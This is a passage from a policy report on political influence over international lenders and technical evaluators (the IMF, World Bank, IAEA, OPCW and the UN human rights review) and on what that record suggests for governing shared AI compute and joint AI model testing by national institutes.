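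Like the informal control that Stone describes, hiding political favours behind a multilateral lender works only in moderation, because a lender known for granting favours no longer hides them well. The lender's other members may also want something different. Dreher and colleagues therefore expect the United States to pay its friends directly and to use multilateral lenders for less friendly countries whose support it needs.

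They tested this with records of 2,530 Security Council decisions from 1946 to 2015, including drafts that were vetoed or won too few votes. For each year, they separated the elected members that always voted with the United States from those that disagreed at least once. Even one disagreement stood out because most decisions were unanimous. They compared both groups with countries outside the Council, using aid and loan data from 1960 onwards.

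| Source of money | Members that always voted with the US | Members that disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| US aid | +42% | No significant change |
| IMF loans | +51% | No significant change |
| World Bank loans | +51% | No significant change |

On these figures, the two multilateral lenders rewarded loyal voters at least as generously as the American government did. Membership alone did not significantly raise IMF loans; the gain appears only among countries that voted with the United States. At the World Bank, the gap between loyal and disloyal members was not statistically significant, so the evidence that votes mattered there is weaker. Dreher and colleagues also cite earlier work by Stone in which strategically important countries received loans with better conditions.

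The analysis then separated friends of the United States from other countries, first by whether a country had received any American aid in the period before it joined the Council. Regular recipients that always voted with the United States received more American aid but no significant increase in multilateral loans. Countries without recent American aid received no increase in American aid, but their IMF loans rose by an estimated 200 per cent or more and their World Bank loans by more than an estimated 150 per cent. A second measure of friendship, based on votes in the General Assembly, gave the same pattern, with IMF loans roughly doubling for the countries whose votes were furthest from those of the United States.

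Dreher and colleagues use Bangladesh as one illustration. In 1979, during its term on the Council, Bangladesh was voting against the United States more often in the General Assembly, and American aid to it fell. IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million that year and to $400 million in 1980, while World Bank lending rose from $156 million in 1978 to $417 million in 1980. In December 1979 Bangladesh supported the resolution that called on Iran to release its American hostages. The sequence fits the hypothesis, but Bangladesh was very poor and might have qualified for loans anyway. Such cases can also be disputed. The IMF has publicly rejected the claim in earlier studies that it treated Tanzania leniently while the country was on the Council in the 1970s.

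The statistics have a weakness that the simpler studies of membership avoid, because governments choose how to vote even though rotation determines when their votes become valuable. A new government that wants better relations with the West might vote with Washington and, for its own reasons, adopt policies that qualify it for an IMF loan. Dreher and colleagues adjust for how closely each country voted with the United States in the General Assembly the year before. This helps, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations.

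The very large estimates for unfriendly countries should also be treated with caution, because their direction is more credible than their size. About 80 per cent of the annual observations for eligible countries show some American aid, so probably few Council members received none. Countries were under an IMF programme in only about a third of the years in the data, so a rise of 200 per cent combines countries that got a loan they would not otherwise have had with countries that got a larger loan.

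### Null results and staff ratings

If Council members simply became better borrowers, every development bank should have lent them more. Dreher and colleagues checked two lenders where American influence is weaker. The United States does not belong to the Islamic Development Bank, and it has much less say at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development than at the IMF or the World Bank. They found no link at either bank between voting with the United States and receiving more loans. These null results tie the favours to the lenders that the United States dominates. The two banks may still lend for political reasons, since a test built around American interests would miss lending that served Saudi or German ones.

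*Institutional Autonomy and Donor Strategic Interest in Multilateral Foreign Aid* (Denly, 2021), a working paper, argues that researchers have overestimated the power of donor governments. Staff at the World Bank and three regional development banks rate borrowing countries on matters such as economic management and public administration, and the banks use these ratings to divide up their low-interest loans. World Bank staff started the practice themselves. Many country offices contribute to the ratings and colleagues elsewhere review them, so a donor that wanted to distort them would have to influence hundreds of people every year.

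At the World Bank, Denly found that the ratings predicted lending more consistently than Security Council seats, board seats or agreement with American foreign policy, although each of these had some predictive power. At the African and Asian development banks, none of the political measures predicted more lending. At the Inter-American Development Bank, a Security Council seat predicted more lending, while the ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. Denly also repeated earlier studies that had left the ratings out. Adding them changed the conclusions about total lending, but mostly not those about narrower steps, such as how a bank prepares a project.

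Denly's results are less at odds with the vote-buying studies than they first appear. In Kuziemko and Werker's data, countries sat on the Security Council in only about 6 per cent of the annual observations, so a seat could greatly increase a country's loans for two years and still explain very little of a bank's total lending. The data for the regional banks also cover only 10 to 15 years, and an effect is harder to detect with so few Council terms. Dreher and colleagues similarly argue that multilateral lending looks less political on average because powerful members interfere selectively. The average is therefore less reassuring for a country whose application matters to the largest shareholder than for a typical borrower.

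Denly also notes in the staff's favour that the World Bank's board almost never rejects a loan that management proposes, even when the United States opposes it. That would be strong evidence of independence if management proposed loans without considering the American reaction. Dreher and colleagues say that management shapes its proposals in advance to avoid American opposition. If so, the loans that Washington most dislikes may never reach the board. We cannot tell from the voting record which account is right.

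### How far the evidence applies to compute

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways to spread the benefits of AI. Governments and companies could share resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and skilled staff. They could also share access to finished systems, for example through applications, open-source models or an API (an interface through which outside software uses a model), or share money from company profits or taxes. The lending studies apply most directly to sharing money, because an international fund that distributed AI revenue would be another development agency, and its largest contributor would have the same reasons to influence it.

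Machine time and API access might be even more useful for political favours than loans, because an operator can grant them quickly, divide them into small amounts and withdraw them at any moment. A shared data centre with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours to allocate in a year. If its managers moved 1 per cent of them to a university in a country whose vote a large member needed, the university would gain the use of 100 chips for a year, and few of the other users would notice. Once the vote no longer mattered, the managers could let the extra hours expire. High demand could also make favouritism worse. In the World Bank board study, the advantage of sitting on the board grew when more countries wanted loans, and a shared AI facility might have long queues from its first day.

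The IMF can lend money without an export licence, but an allocator would need one from the exporting government to ship chips. This makes the dirty-work strategy harder to use, because the licence would be evidence that the exporter had agreed to supply an unfriendly country, and opponents at home could attack that decision as easily as they could attack open aid. Remote access to a shared machine would be easier to disguise than a shipment.

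Exporters might use an international body to avoid blame for refusals. A government that refuses chips to an ally causes a public quarrel, but if an international committee refuses them, the government can express regret and blame the rules. Dreher and colleagues expect states to use multilateral channels for unsavoury arrangements in trade and security as well as finance, but they tested only aid and loans. The lending studies mostly measure rewards. Members that disagreed with the United States had no statistically significant loss of aid or lending overall, although individual countries sometimes lost support. Yemen, for example, lost American aid after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq.

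The threat of refusal would probably be more powerful with chips than with money. A government that one lender turns away can often try another, but it has few alternative sources of advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the problems of benefit sharing, since a powerful state could use access to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. They also observe that a supplying state may see an advantage in what a country seeking technological independence sees as a danger.

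Military uses also make favouritism harder to identify. A country's alliances reveal very little about how poor it is, so loans that follow alliances are suspicious. An allocator of chips could defend the same pattern as a precaution against diversion to a hostile army. The Security Council method could help, because winning a two-year seat does not make a country less likely to divert chips. If its allocation rose during the term and fell afterwards, security would be a poor explanation. Researchers would need the body to publish many years of allocations.

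The type of decision would also matter. Denly argues that donors find it hardest to control tasks that take a long time, and contrasts development banks with the IMF, which lends in emergencies. An annual competition for research computing, in which many reviewers apply published scores, would resemble a development bank's low-interest lending, where Kaja and Werker found no significant favouritism towards board members. A decision to cut off a country's access after a security alarm would be more like an IMF rescue. A single AI body might do both, and a good record in the annual competition would be weak evidence of how it would behave in an emergency.

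How much this matters depends on how scarce compute remains. Dennis and colleagues note that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely on their own. In that case, countries could buy what they needed, and an allocator would have little to offer in exchange for a vote. An allocator would have the most political leverage when compute was too scarce for most countries to get it elsewhere, which is also when they would most want an allocator to exist.

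## Can a technical verdict survive when powerful members dislike it?

Favouritism is harder to detect in evaluation than in lending. Researchers can compare the sums that similar countries received in loans, but an evaluation is a judgement about one country's laboratories, weapons or laws, and outsiders rarely know what an impartial evaluator would have concluded. Four international evaluators have left unusually full records of what happened when governments cared about the result. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the OPCW investigates chemical weapons, the World Bank used to rank countries by their business regulations, and the UN's Universal Periodic Review has governments assess one another's human rights.

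In the clearest cases at the two weapons bodies, pressure affected votes, timing and an appointment rather than measurements. World Bank staff changed the data, and the Bank did not publicly admit it for nearly three years.

### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA separates inspection from judgement. Inspectors from the secretariat visit sites, take samples and write reports. The 35 governments on the Board of Governors then decide whether the findings amount to non-compliance and whether to report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, where all members sit, elects the other 22 governments for two-year terms and tries to balance the regions.

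Thirteen governments are too few to pass a resolution on a board of 35. If they voted together, they could block the appointment of a director general, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the board. But they include the United States, Russia and China, and would seldom agree on whom to block. An AI board that reserved seats for the countries with leading developers would bring the same rivals together.

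The board has twice found Iran in breach of its obligations and twice reported it to the Security Council.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Voted for |
| June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Voted against |
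| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Voted against |

The technical finding behind the earlier votes was fairly solid. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The pressure was on how members voted. In January 2006 the American ambassador to India, David Mulford, warned publicly that a planned US-India nuclear deal would probably fail in Congress if India did not support referring Iran to the Security Council. India voted for the referral. The Security Council then imposed several rounds of sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief.

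The later votes arose from an investigation, begun in 2018, into uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. In June 2024, with the traces at two of the three original sites still unexplained, the board censured Iran by 20 votes to 2, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The inspectors sent members a highly critical report on 31 May 2025. Twelve days later the board adopted a resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The resolution found "many failures" to cooperate since 2019, according to Ky Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*.

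Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment site the same day, as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. In September 2025 the three European governments used a clause of the 2015 deal to restore the old UN sanctions without a new vote. Russia and China could not veto the restored sanctions but refused to recognise them.

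Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 but voted against doing so 20 years later, a change that the inspectors' evidence cannot explain by itself. Both countries' relations with the West had become much worse, but they also had a less partisan reason to object, since the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied with it. The board's majority also chose when to act. Iran's failures had accumulated since 2019, so the board could have made its second finding earlier or later. It then took almost 15 months to refer Iran, compared with little more than four months after the first finding.

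One test for a political criterion is how the board treated South Korea, an American ally. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. The quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated with the inspectors, so the difference may be justified on technical grounds. There are too few cases to tell how much the alliance helped.

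Iran also accuses the agency's staff of bias. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Iran's mission in Vienna demanding an end to "politically influenced reporting". No public evidence suggests that inspectors falsified a sample. Bias more plausibly enters through the information that leads them to a site. The agency has no spies and relies partly on members' intelligence services. In 2005 the United States showed it documents from a laptop that reportedly came from Iran, and Iran dismissed them as forgeries. In 2018 Israel's prime minister said a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store, and inspectors later found uranium particles there. A government with a good intelligence service can steer inspectors towards its enemies and withhold what it knows about its friends, even if every result is reported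 accurately.

Inspectors can at least check what members tell them. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. His verdict stood and turned out to be right, but it did not stop the United States, the agency's most powerful member, which had argued the opposite and invaded Iraq within two weeks.

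Since June 2025 the IAEA has had trouble reaching any verdict on Iran's most important nuclear material, its highly enriched uranium. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms before the attacks, and inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites to look for it, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The bombing is the main reason. But after the board passed another resolution in November 2025, by 19 votes to 3, Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). An evaluator that depends on the cooperation of the country it judges may lose access when it publishes an unwelcome result. An AI evaluator would face this problem whenever a developer could withdraw its model from testing.

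### The OPCW: removing the head

The founders of the OPCW modelled it on the IAEA, with a technical secretariat, an Executive Council of 41 governments and a conference of all members. They also made one kind of inspection hard for governments to stop. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 members reappointed him by acclamation for a term due to end in May 2005. *Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes in international organisations, records how he lost the post.

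1. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign. He refused.
2. On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. It received 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. It needed two-thirds of all council members, or 28 votes, so it failed.
3. The United States then requested a special session of the full conference.
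4. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The United States lost the council vote on dismissing Bustani but won the conference vote, partly because the two bodies treated abstentions differently. In the council, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, because the threshold depended on the total membership. Abstentions did not count in the conference, so 48 votes were enough even though 50 of the 98 governments present did not support the motion. Governments that disliked the dismissal but did not want to quarrel with Washington could abstain in both bodies, but their abstentions protected Bustani only in the council.

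The American complaints included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and low staff morale. Bustani said he was removed because he had tried to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors about a year before the American invasion. He also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

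The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision by its highest organ. The judges replied that dismissing an international official is an administrative act, even if the motive is political. They found that the conference had given "extremely vague" reasons and that Bustani had had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. They held that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if members could dismiss a head at will. The judges did not rule on whether the complaints about his management were true, and they did not need to decide whether the threat over funding was a misuse of authority.

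The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal 15 months after the vote, when the OPCW already had a new head and he was not asking for his job back. The OPCW had to pay his lost salary, €50,000 for the injury and €5,000 in costs. The government that had demanded his removal paid nothing directly. No inspection result was in dispute, and nobody had altered one. This kind of pressure affects future findings, because the next head of the secretariat knows that the last one was dismissed after annoying its largest funder.

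### The OPCW: naming the attacker in Syria

During Syria's civil war, OPCW fact-finders could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint investigation with the United Nations named culprits, including the Syrian government, until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 for a British proposal to let the secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

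Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that only the Security Council could do so. The proposal's supporters answered that a ban on chemical weapons meant little if nobody could name those who broke it. Neither arrangement was clearly free of politics. Russia's legal complaint had some substance, since members had expanded the secretariat's task by a vote without amending the treaty. But leaving blame to the Security Council would have let Russia, Syria's closest ally, veto any formal accusation against Syria.

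The main dispute over evidence concerns an attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The fact-finders reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine gas. Russia maintained that opposition groups had staged the scene. Its claim gained support that May, when an internal engineering assessment leaked. In it, an OPCW inspector judged that two gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector complained that managers had removed important doubts from an earlier draft.

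An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that the two inspectors had played limited roles in the investigation and had not seen much of the later analysis. The new attribution team then examined Douma separately and rejected the possibility that the attack had been staged. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name.

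The evidence favours the OPCW's conclusion, because a second team reached it after considering Russia's explanation. The leaks show that staff disagreed, but not that a government dictated the answer. Managers who overrule a colleague may be exercising normal scientific judgement. Outsiders cannot settle every detail, because the organisation keeps much of the underlying material confidential, and this secrecy has helped its critics. Bustani took up the dissenting inspectors' cause, and Russia invited him to address the Security Council in October 2020. Only China and South Africa joined Russia in voting to hear him, so the proposal failed.

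Members acted on the secretariat's findings in 2021 by suspending some of Syria's rights in the organisation, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. The finding survived Russia's opposition because the conference could act by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A body that needed Russia's consent would probably have produced no finding about responsibility.

### The World Bank and the altered rankings

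For 17 years the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared greatly about their rank. In 2021 the Bank published *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, by lawyers it had hired to explain the irregularities (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The lawyers reconstructed how China's position in the 2018 edition changed in October 2017, two weeks before publication.

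1. On 16 October managers approved the report for printing. China had fallen from 78th to 85th, because similarly placed countries had improved faster.
2. On 17 October aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate what would happen if China's data included Hong Kong's. China would have risen to 70th.
3. On 18 October the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked for a simulation that used the better result from Beijing or Shanghai instead of their weighted average.
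4. On 19 October the head of the research department told her that this method would raise other countries too. He suggested publishing the real numbers with an explanation.
5. A small group of managers instead changed three individual data points, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point and the country returned to 78th place.

The managers had looked for data that was open to reasonable question and that they could change without affecting other countries. A Chinese law on secured lending met both conditions, because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had the same law. The team had first refused China full credit for the law and now gave it more. An outside expert who reviewed only that decision might have found it defensible. The reason for reopening it was improper, but nobody could have seen that reason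 in the published table.

The Bank was then asking its shareholders for more capital and wanted China's support. Chinese officials had complained about China's ranking for months, but Machen and colleagues did not accuse them of improper conduct, since many governments made similar complaints. The pressure to change the data came from the Bank's own leaders. The head of research said Georgieva thanked him after the change for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

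The people involved dispute much of this. Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation* reported that Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations". Kim said that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's ranking for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered any change, but thought it likely that his staff were trying to produce the result they believed he wanted. Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and a founder of the ranking, denied revising the report, but the investigators did not believe him because emails and building-access records contradicted his account. In October 2021 the IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept Georgieva in her post, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

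The changes to the 2020 edition had less to do with powerful governments. Jordan was due to top the list of most improved countries, with Saudi Arabia second. On Djankov's instructions, the team first rechecked Jordan's data, found them correct, and then raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan. One change, to the time needed to comply with a new tax, also altered the data for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar system, but its rank stayed the same.

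Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, partly on subjects the ranking measured, so a better score made the advice look effective. The investigators considered this one of several likely motives. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points because Djankov doubted its reforms were real, even though his team had confirmed most of them. He also brought forward a change of method after learning it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The investigators found no sign that the president's office or the board took part in any of the 2020 changes.

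Those findings make *Doing Business* a poor example of political capture by a dominant bloc. The beneficiaries changed from one edition to the next, and the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, does not appear among them. A single manager's suspicion was enough to hurt Azerbaijan. The China episode was still political. The managers would have left the score alone if the Bank had not needed China's goodwill, which shows that a body can bend its results for whichever member it needs at the time.

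Staff knew the changes were wrong but kept quiet. Many feared Djankov, who had told a meeting that he would find out if anyone complained to the ethics office. Some worked on short contracts and would have had to leave the United States if the Bank did not renew them. Several of the rules he broke had never been written down, so nobody could point to a document that forbade what he was doing.

Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, raised concerns about Chile's scores in January 2018 and resigned within two weeks, according to the Center for Global Development. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer recalls warning that the rankings were easy to manipulate. The matter then went quiet until another member of the team came forward in 2020. The Bank acknowledged irregularities that August in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* and ended the ranking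 in September 2021.

### Allies and rivals in the Universal Periodic Review

In the Universal Periodic Review, every UN member takes a turn answering for its human rights record. Other governments make recommendations, and the government under review decides which to accept. The process has no inspectorate whose findings a board could ignore, so political interests can enter as soon as a government chooses what to criticise.

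*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, a 2021 study by the political scientists Terman and Byun, used data from the review to show that governments do criticise their friends, but tend to choose safer topics. Governments concentrate on sensitive issues, meaning those that undermine a regime's power and legitimacy, when they criticise adversaries. The degree of politicisation therefore varies from one human right to another.

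Counting recommendations would not reveal this. Suppose a country's rival and its ally each make ten recommendations to it. Eight of the rival's are about torture and rigged elections and two are about access for disabled people, while the ally's split is the reverse. All 20 may be accurate. A researcher would have to classify the topics and compare many pairs of governments to see that alliances had influenced what each one raised. The result is a tendency across many reviews, so it can't show that any particular recommendation was insincere.

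Criticism from a rival can be both politically motivated and true. Terman's later book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* argues that politicisation is integral to this kind of criticism. In her account, allies are the most effective critics but hesitate to impose serious penalties, while rivals condemn readily and their criticism often backfires. If governments tested one another's AI models, alliances might similarly influence which tests they chose.

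### Altered measurements and altered decisions

The way outsiders learned about the pressure differed greatly between the cases.

| Case | What pressure changed, or allegedly changed | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Iran | Votes and their timing | Diplomats reported the tallies the same day |
| Bustani's dismissal | The head of the secretariat | A recorded vote, and later a court ruling |
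| OPCW and Douma | According to Russia, the staff's conclusions | Leaked internal documents |
| *Doing Business* | The data | An insider's complaint, nearly three years after the China changes |
| Universal Periodic Review | The choice of topics | Statistical comparison of many recommendations |

Political decisions were much easier to detect than altered measurements. When a board votes on an inspector's report, anyone who has the report can check whether the decision follows from it, even if the board's motives remain uncertain. *Doing Business* published only a final table, which already contained the political adjustment. To explain the adjustment, investigators collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen people, but the central figures still disagree about what happened.

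This difference also means the record may look better than it should, because a successful manipulation of data, unlike an open vote, enters the record only if somebody talks. We know of one clear case of altered measurements among these bodies and cannot tell how many others went unnoticed. The IAEA's and OPCW's records are therefore better evidence of how members voted than of whether the two bodies' measurements were sound.

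Measurements at the weapons bodies may be harder to change. Both can send physical samples to laboratories in several countries, so a manager who wanted a different result would need several scientists to go along. Member governments with their own satellites and intelligence can also contradict a false report. *Doing Business* relied on experts' readings of laws and on estimates of how long procedures took, which a few managers could quickly revise.

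AI evaluation resembles both cases. Testers with access to a model can repeat a test, much as a second laboratory can analyse another sample. But graders have to decide whether an answer would help a person make a pathogen, and experts will disagree about borderline answers, as they did about China's lending law. In the imaginary test described earlier, with its limit of 20 dangerous tasks out of 100, a model that helped on 22 would fail. An official who wanted it to pass would only have to persuade the graders that two of those answers were too vague to be useful, and each decision might look reasonable to a reviewer.

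## Who controls shared testing of AI models today?

Governments already test AI models together on a small scale, and their staff have to make borderline grading decisions. Most of this shared testing happens in a network of ten institutes that has no power to approve or forbid a model. In each of the network's three published exercises, two or three institutes led the work, ran the models and built the scoring tools. The openly political tests come from individual national governments, not from the network.

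### A network without China

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first chair was the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*.

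China, which has the second-largest share of the world's compute, is not a member of the network and has no formal say over its methods. It can take part only in wider talks such as those at the United Nations, whose new scientific panel produced its first report in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The US government also had national aims from the start for its own institute, which chaired the international network. At the time of the San Francisco meeting, it set up a national security task force led by the institute, with experts from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, partly to stop adversaries from misusing American AI.

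The main bodies have all since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

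The network now focuses on testing methods. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement on these, and in July they completed their first best-practice guidance, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as building on earlier publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", an American document. American methods can therefore influence how other members test models even when no American staff take part.

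### Has the United States withdrawn?

Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments". The official record supports only part of this. The United States co-led the first joint test in November 2024, its only recorded role in the next was commenting on the cybersecurity analysis, and it took no part in the July 2025 exercise. But an American representative attended the network directors' meeting in Vancouver that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The British announcements of December 2025 and July 2026 list the United States as a member and mention no withdrawal. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* also lists it as a member and credits CAISI with founding the network.

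The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also gave its members little to withdraw from. They never committed to common testing practices in their mission statement, writing only that they "plan to work towards" them. The network has not published a joint exercise since July 2025, so the United States has been absent from only a single exercise.

The United States has stayed in the network but has done its recent joint testing with one close ally. In July 2026, according to NIST, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that the United States still shares methods with the other nine members. It calls for close partners to turn this sharing into regular joint assessments, partly because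 Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as American protectionism. Such assessments could serve a bloc's trade policy even if they were accurate.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of the network's joint tests. It distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how evaluators score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the compute, data, funding and model access it runs on. The paper also distinguishes setting a test's rules from contributing tasks or translations under someone else's rules.

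Adan and colleagues went through the published reports and noted what each institute designed, whether it ran any models, and whether it had direct access to them or worked on another institute's results. This gave them 29 records, one for each of the ten members in each of the three exercises, except for the one exercise the United States missed.

- **The pilot (November 2024).** The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, on which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the report does not name them.
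- **The language and cybersecurity exercise (February 2025).** Singapore ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages on its own platform, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. It also wrote the guide for human annotators and led the analysis. Japan co-led this part, and the UK led the cybersecurity tests.
- **The agent exercise (July 2025).** This covered AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on data leaks and fraud, and the UK again led those on cybersecurity.

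The table counts the exercises in which each institute did each kind of work, out of those in which it has a recorded role.

| Institute | Ran models | Led or co-led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
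| France | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Every institute that led an exercise, or part of one, also ran models in it. Kenya did neither, though its role grew. In February 2025 its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis for that language. By July they had built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which gave Kenya some say over what the exercise tested. France was the only other institute outside the leads to contribute new tasks. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments, so Kenya had almost no say over how the results were measured.

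Canada has no documented model runs either, so poverty doesn't fully explain this. Canada translated, annotated and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did in Kiswahili. The hierarchy is also less fixed than the totals suggest. Japan co-led the language tests and then contributed to the agent exercise without leading it, while the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

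Compute may not have been the main obstacle. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, including the two joint exercises in which Kenya had a role. In another, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of processor time to study speech recognition. Sunbird controlled both the design and the grant that paid for the processors, and its project was one of only two that the researchers rated highly independent. Projects that controlled only their design were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Testing a frontier model's hacking skills would also cost far more than Sunbird's study.

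Mistral Large and Gemma 2 both have downloadable weights, so in principle Kenya could have rented machines and repeated the language tests itself. It would need the developer's permission to run a closed model's weights, and most countries can't compel a developer to give it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions it studied legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

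CAISI is much better placed to test frontier models. It has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. The United States may have left the network's last joint test to others, but the network could not easily replace US access to American frontier models.

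### Errors in the automatic scoring

The institutes had thousands of answers to mark, too many for people alone, so they had AI models score them and human reviewers check the results. In the language exercise, the automatic scores differed from the reviewers' more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 per cent, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories.

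No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya had no control over the scorer, so the people best placed to notice these errors had the least power to correct them. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of roles caused the errors, and a figure in their appendix supports this caution. Japanese had the worst result in the earlier exercise, at 18.9 per cent, even though Japan co-led it and ran its own tests.

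Errors of this size make manipulation possible. The model in the earlier example narrowly failed because it helped on 22 of the 100 dangerous tasks. If human reviewers had reached that count, an automatic scorer whose labels differed from theirs on 15 answers could produce any count from 7 to 37, depending on the direction of the errors. An institute with several scorers to choose from could pass or fail the model without changing any of its answers. Human checks would expose this if enough of the reviewers came from outside the lead institute and could publish their findings.

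### What the roles can and cannot prove

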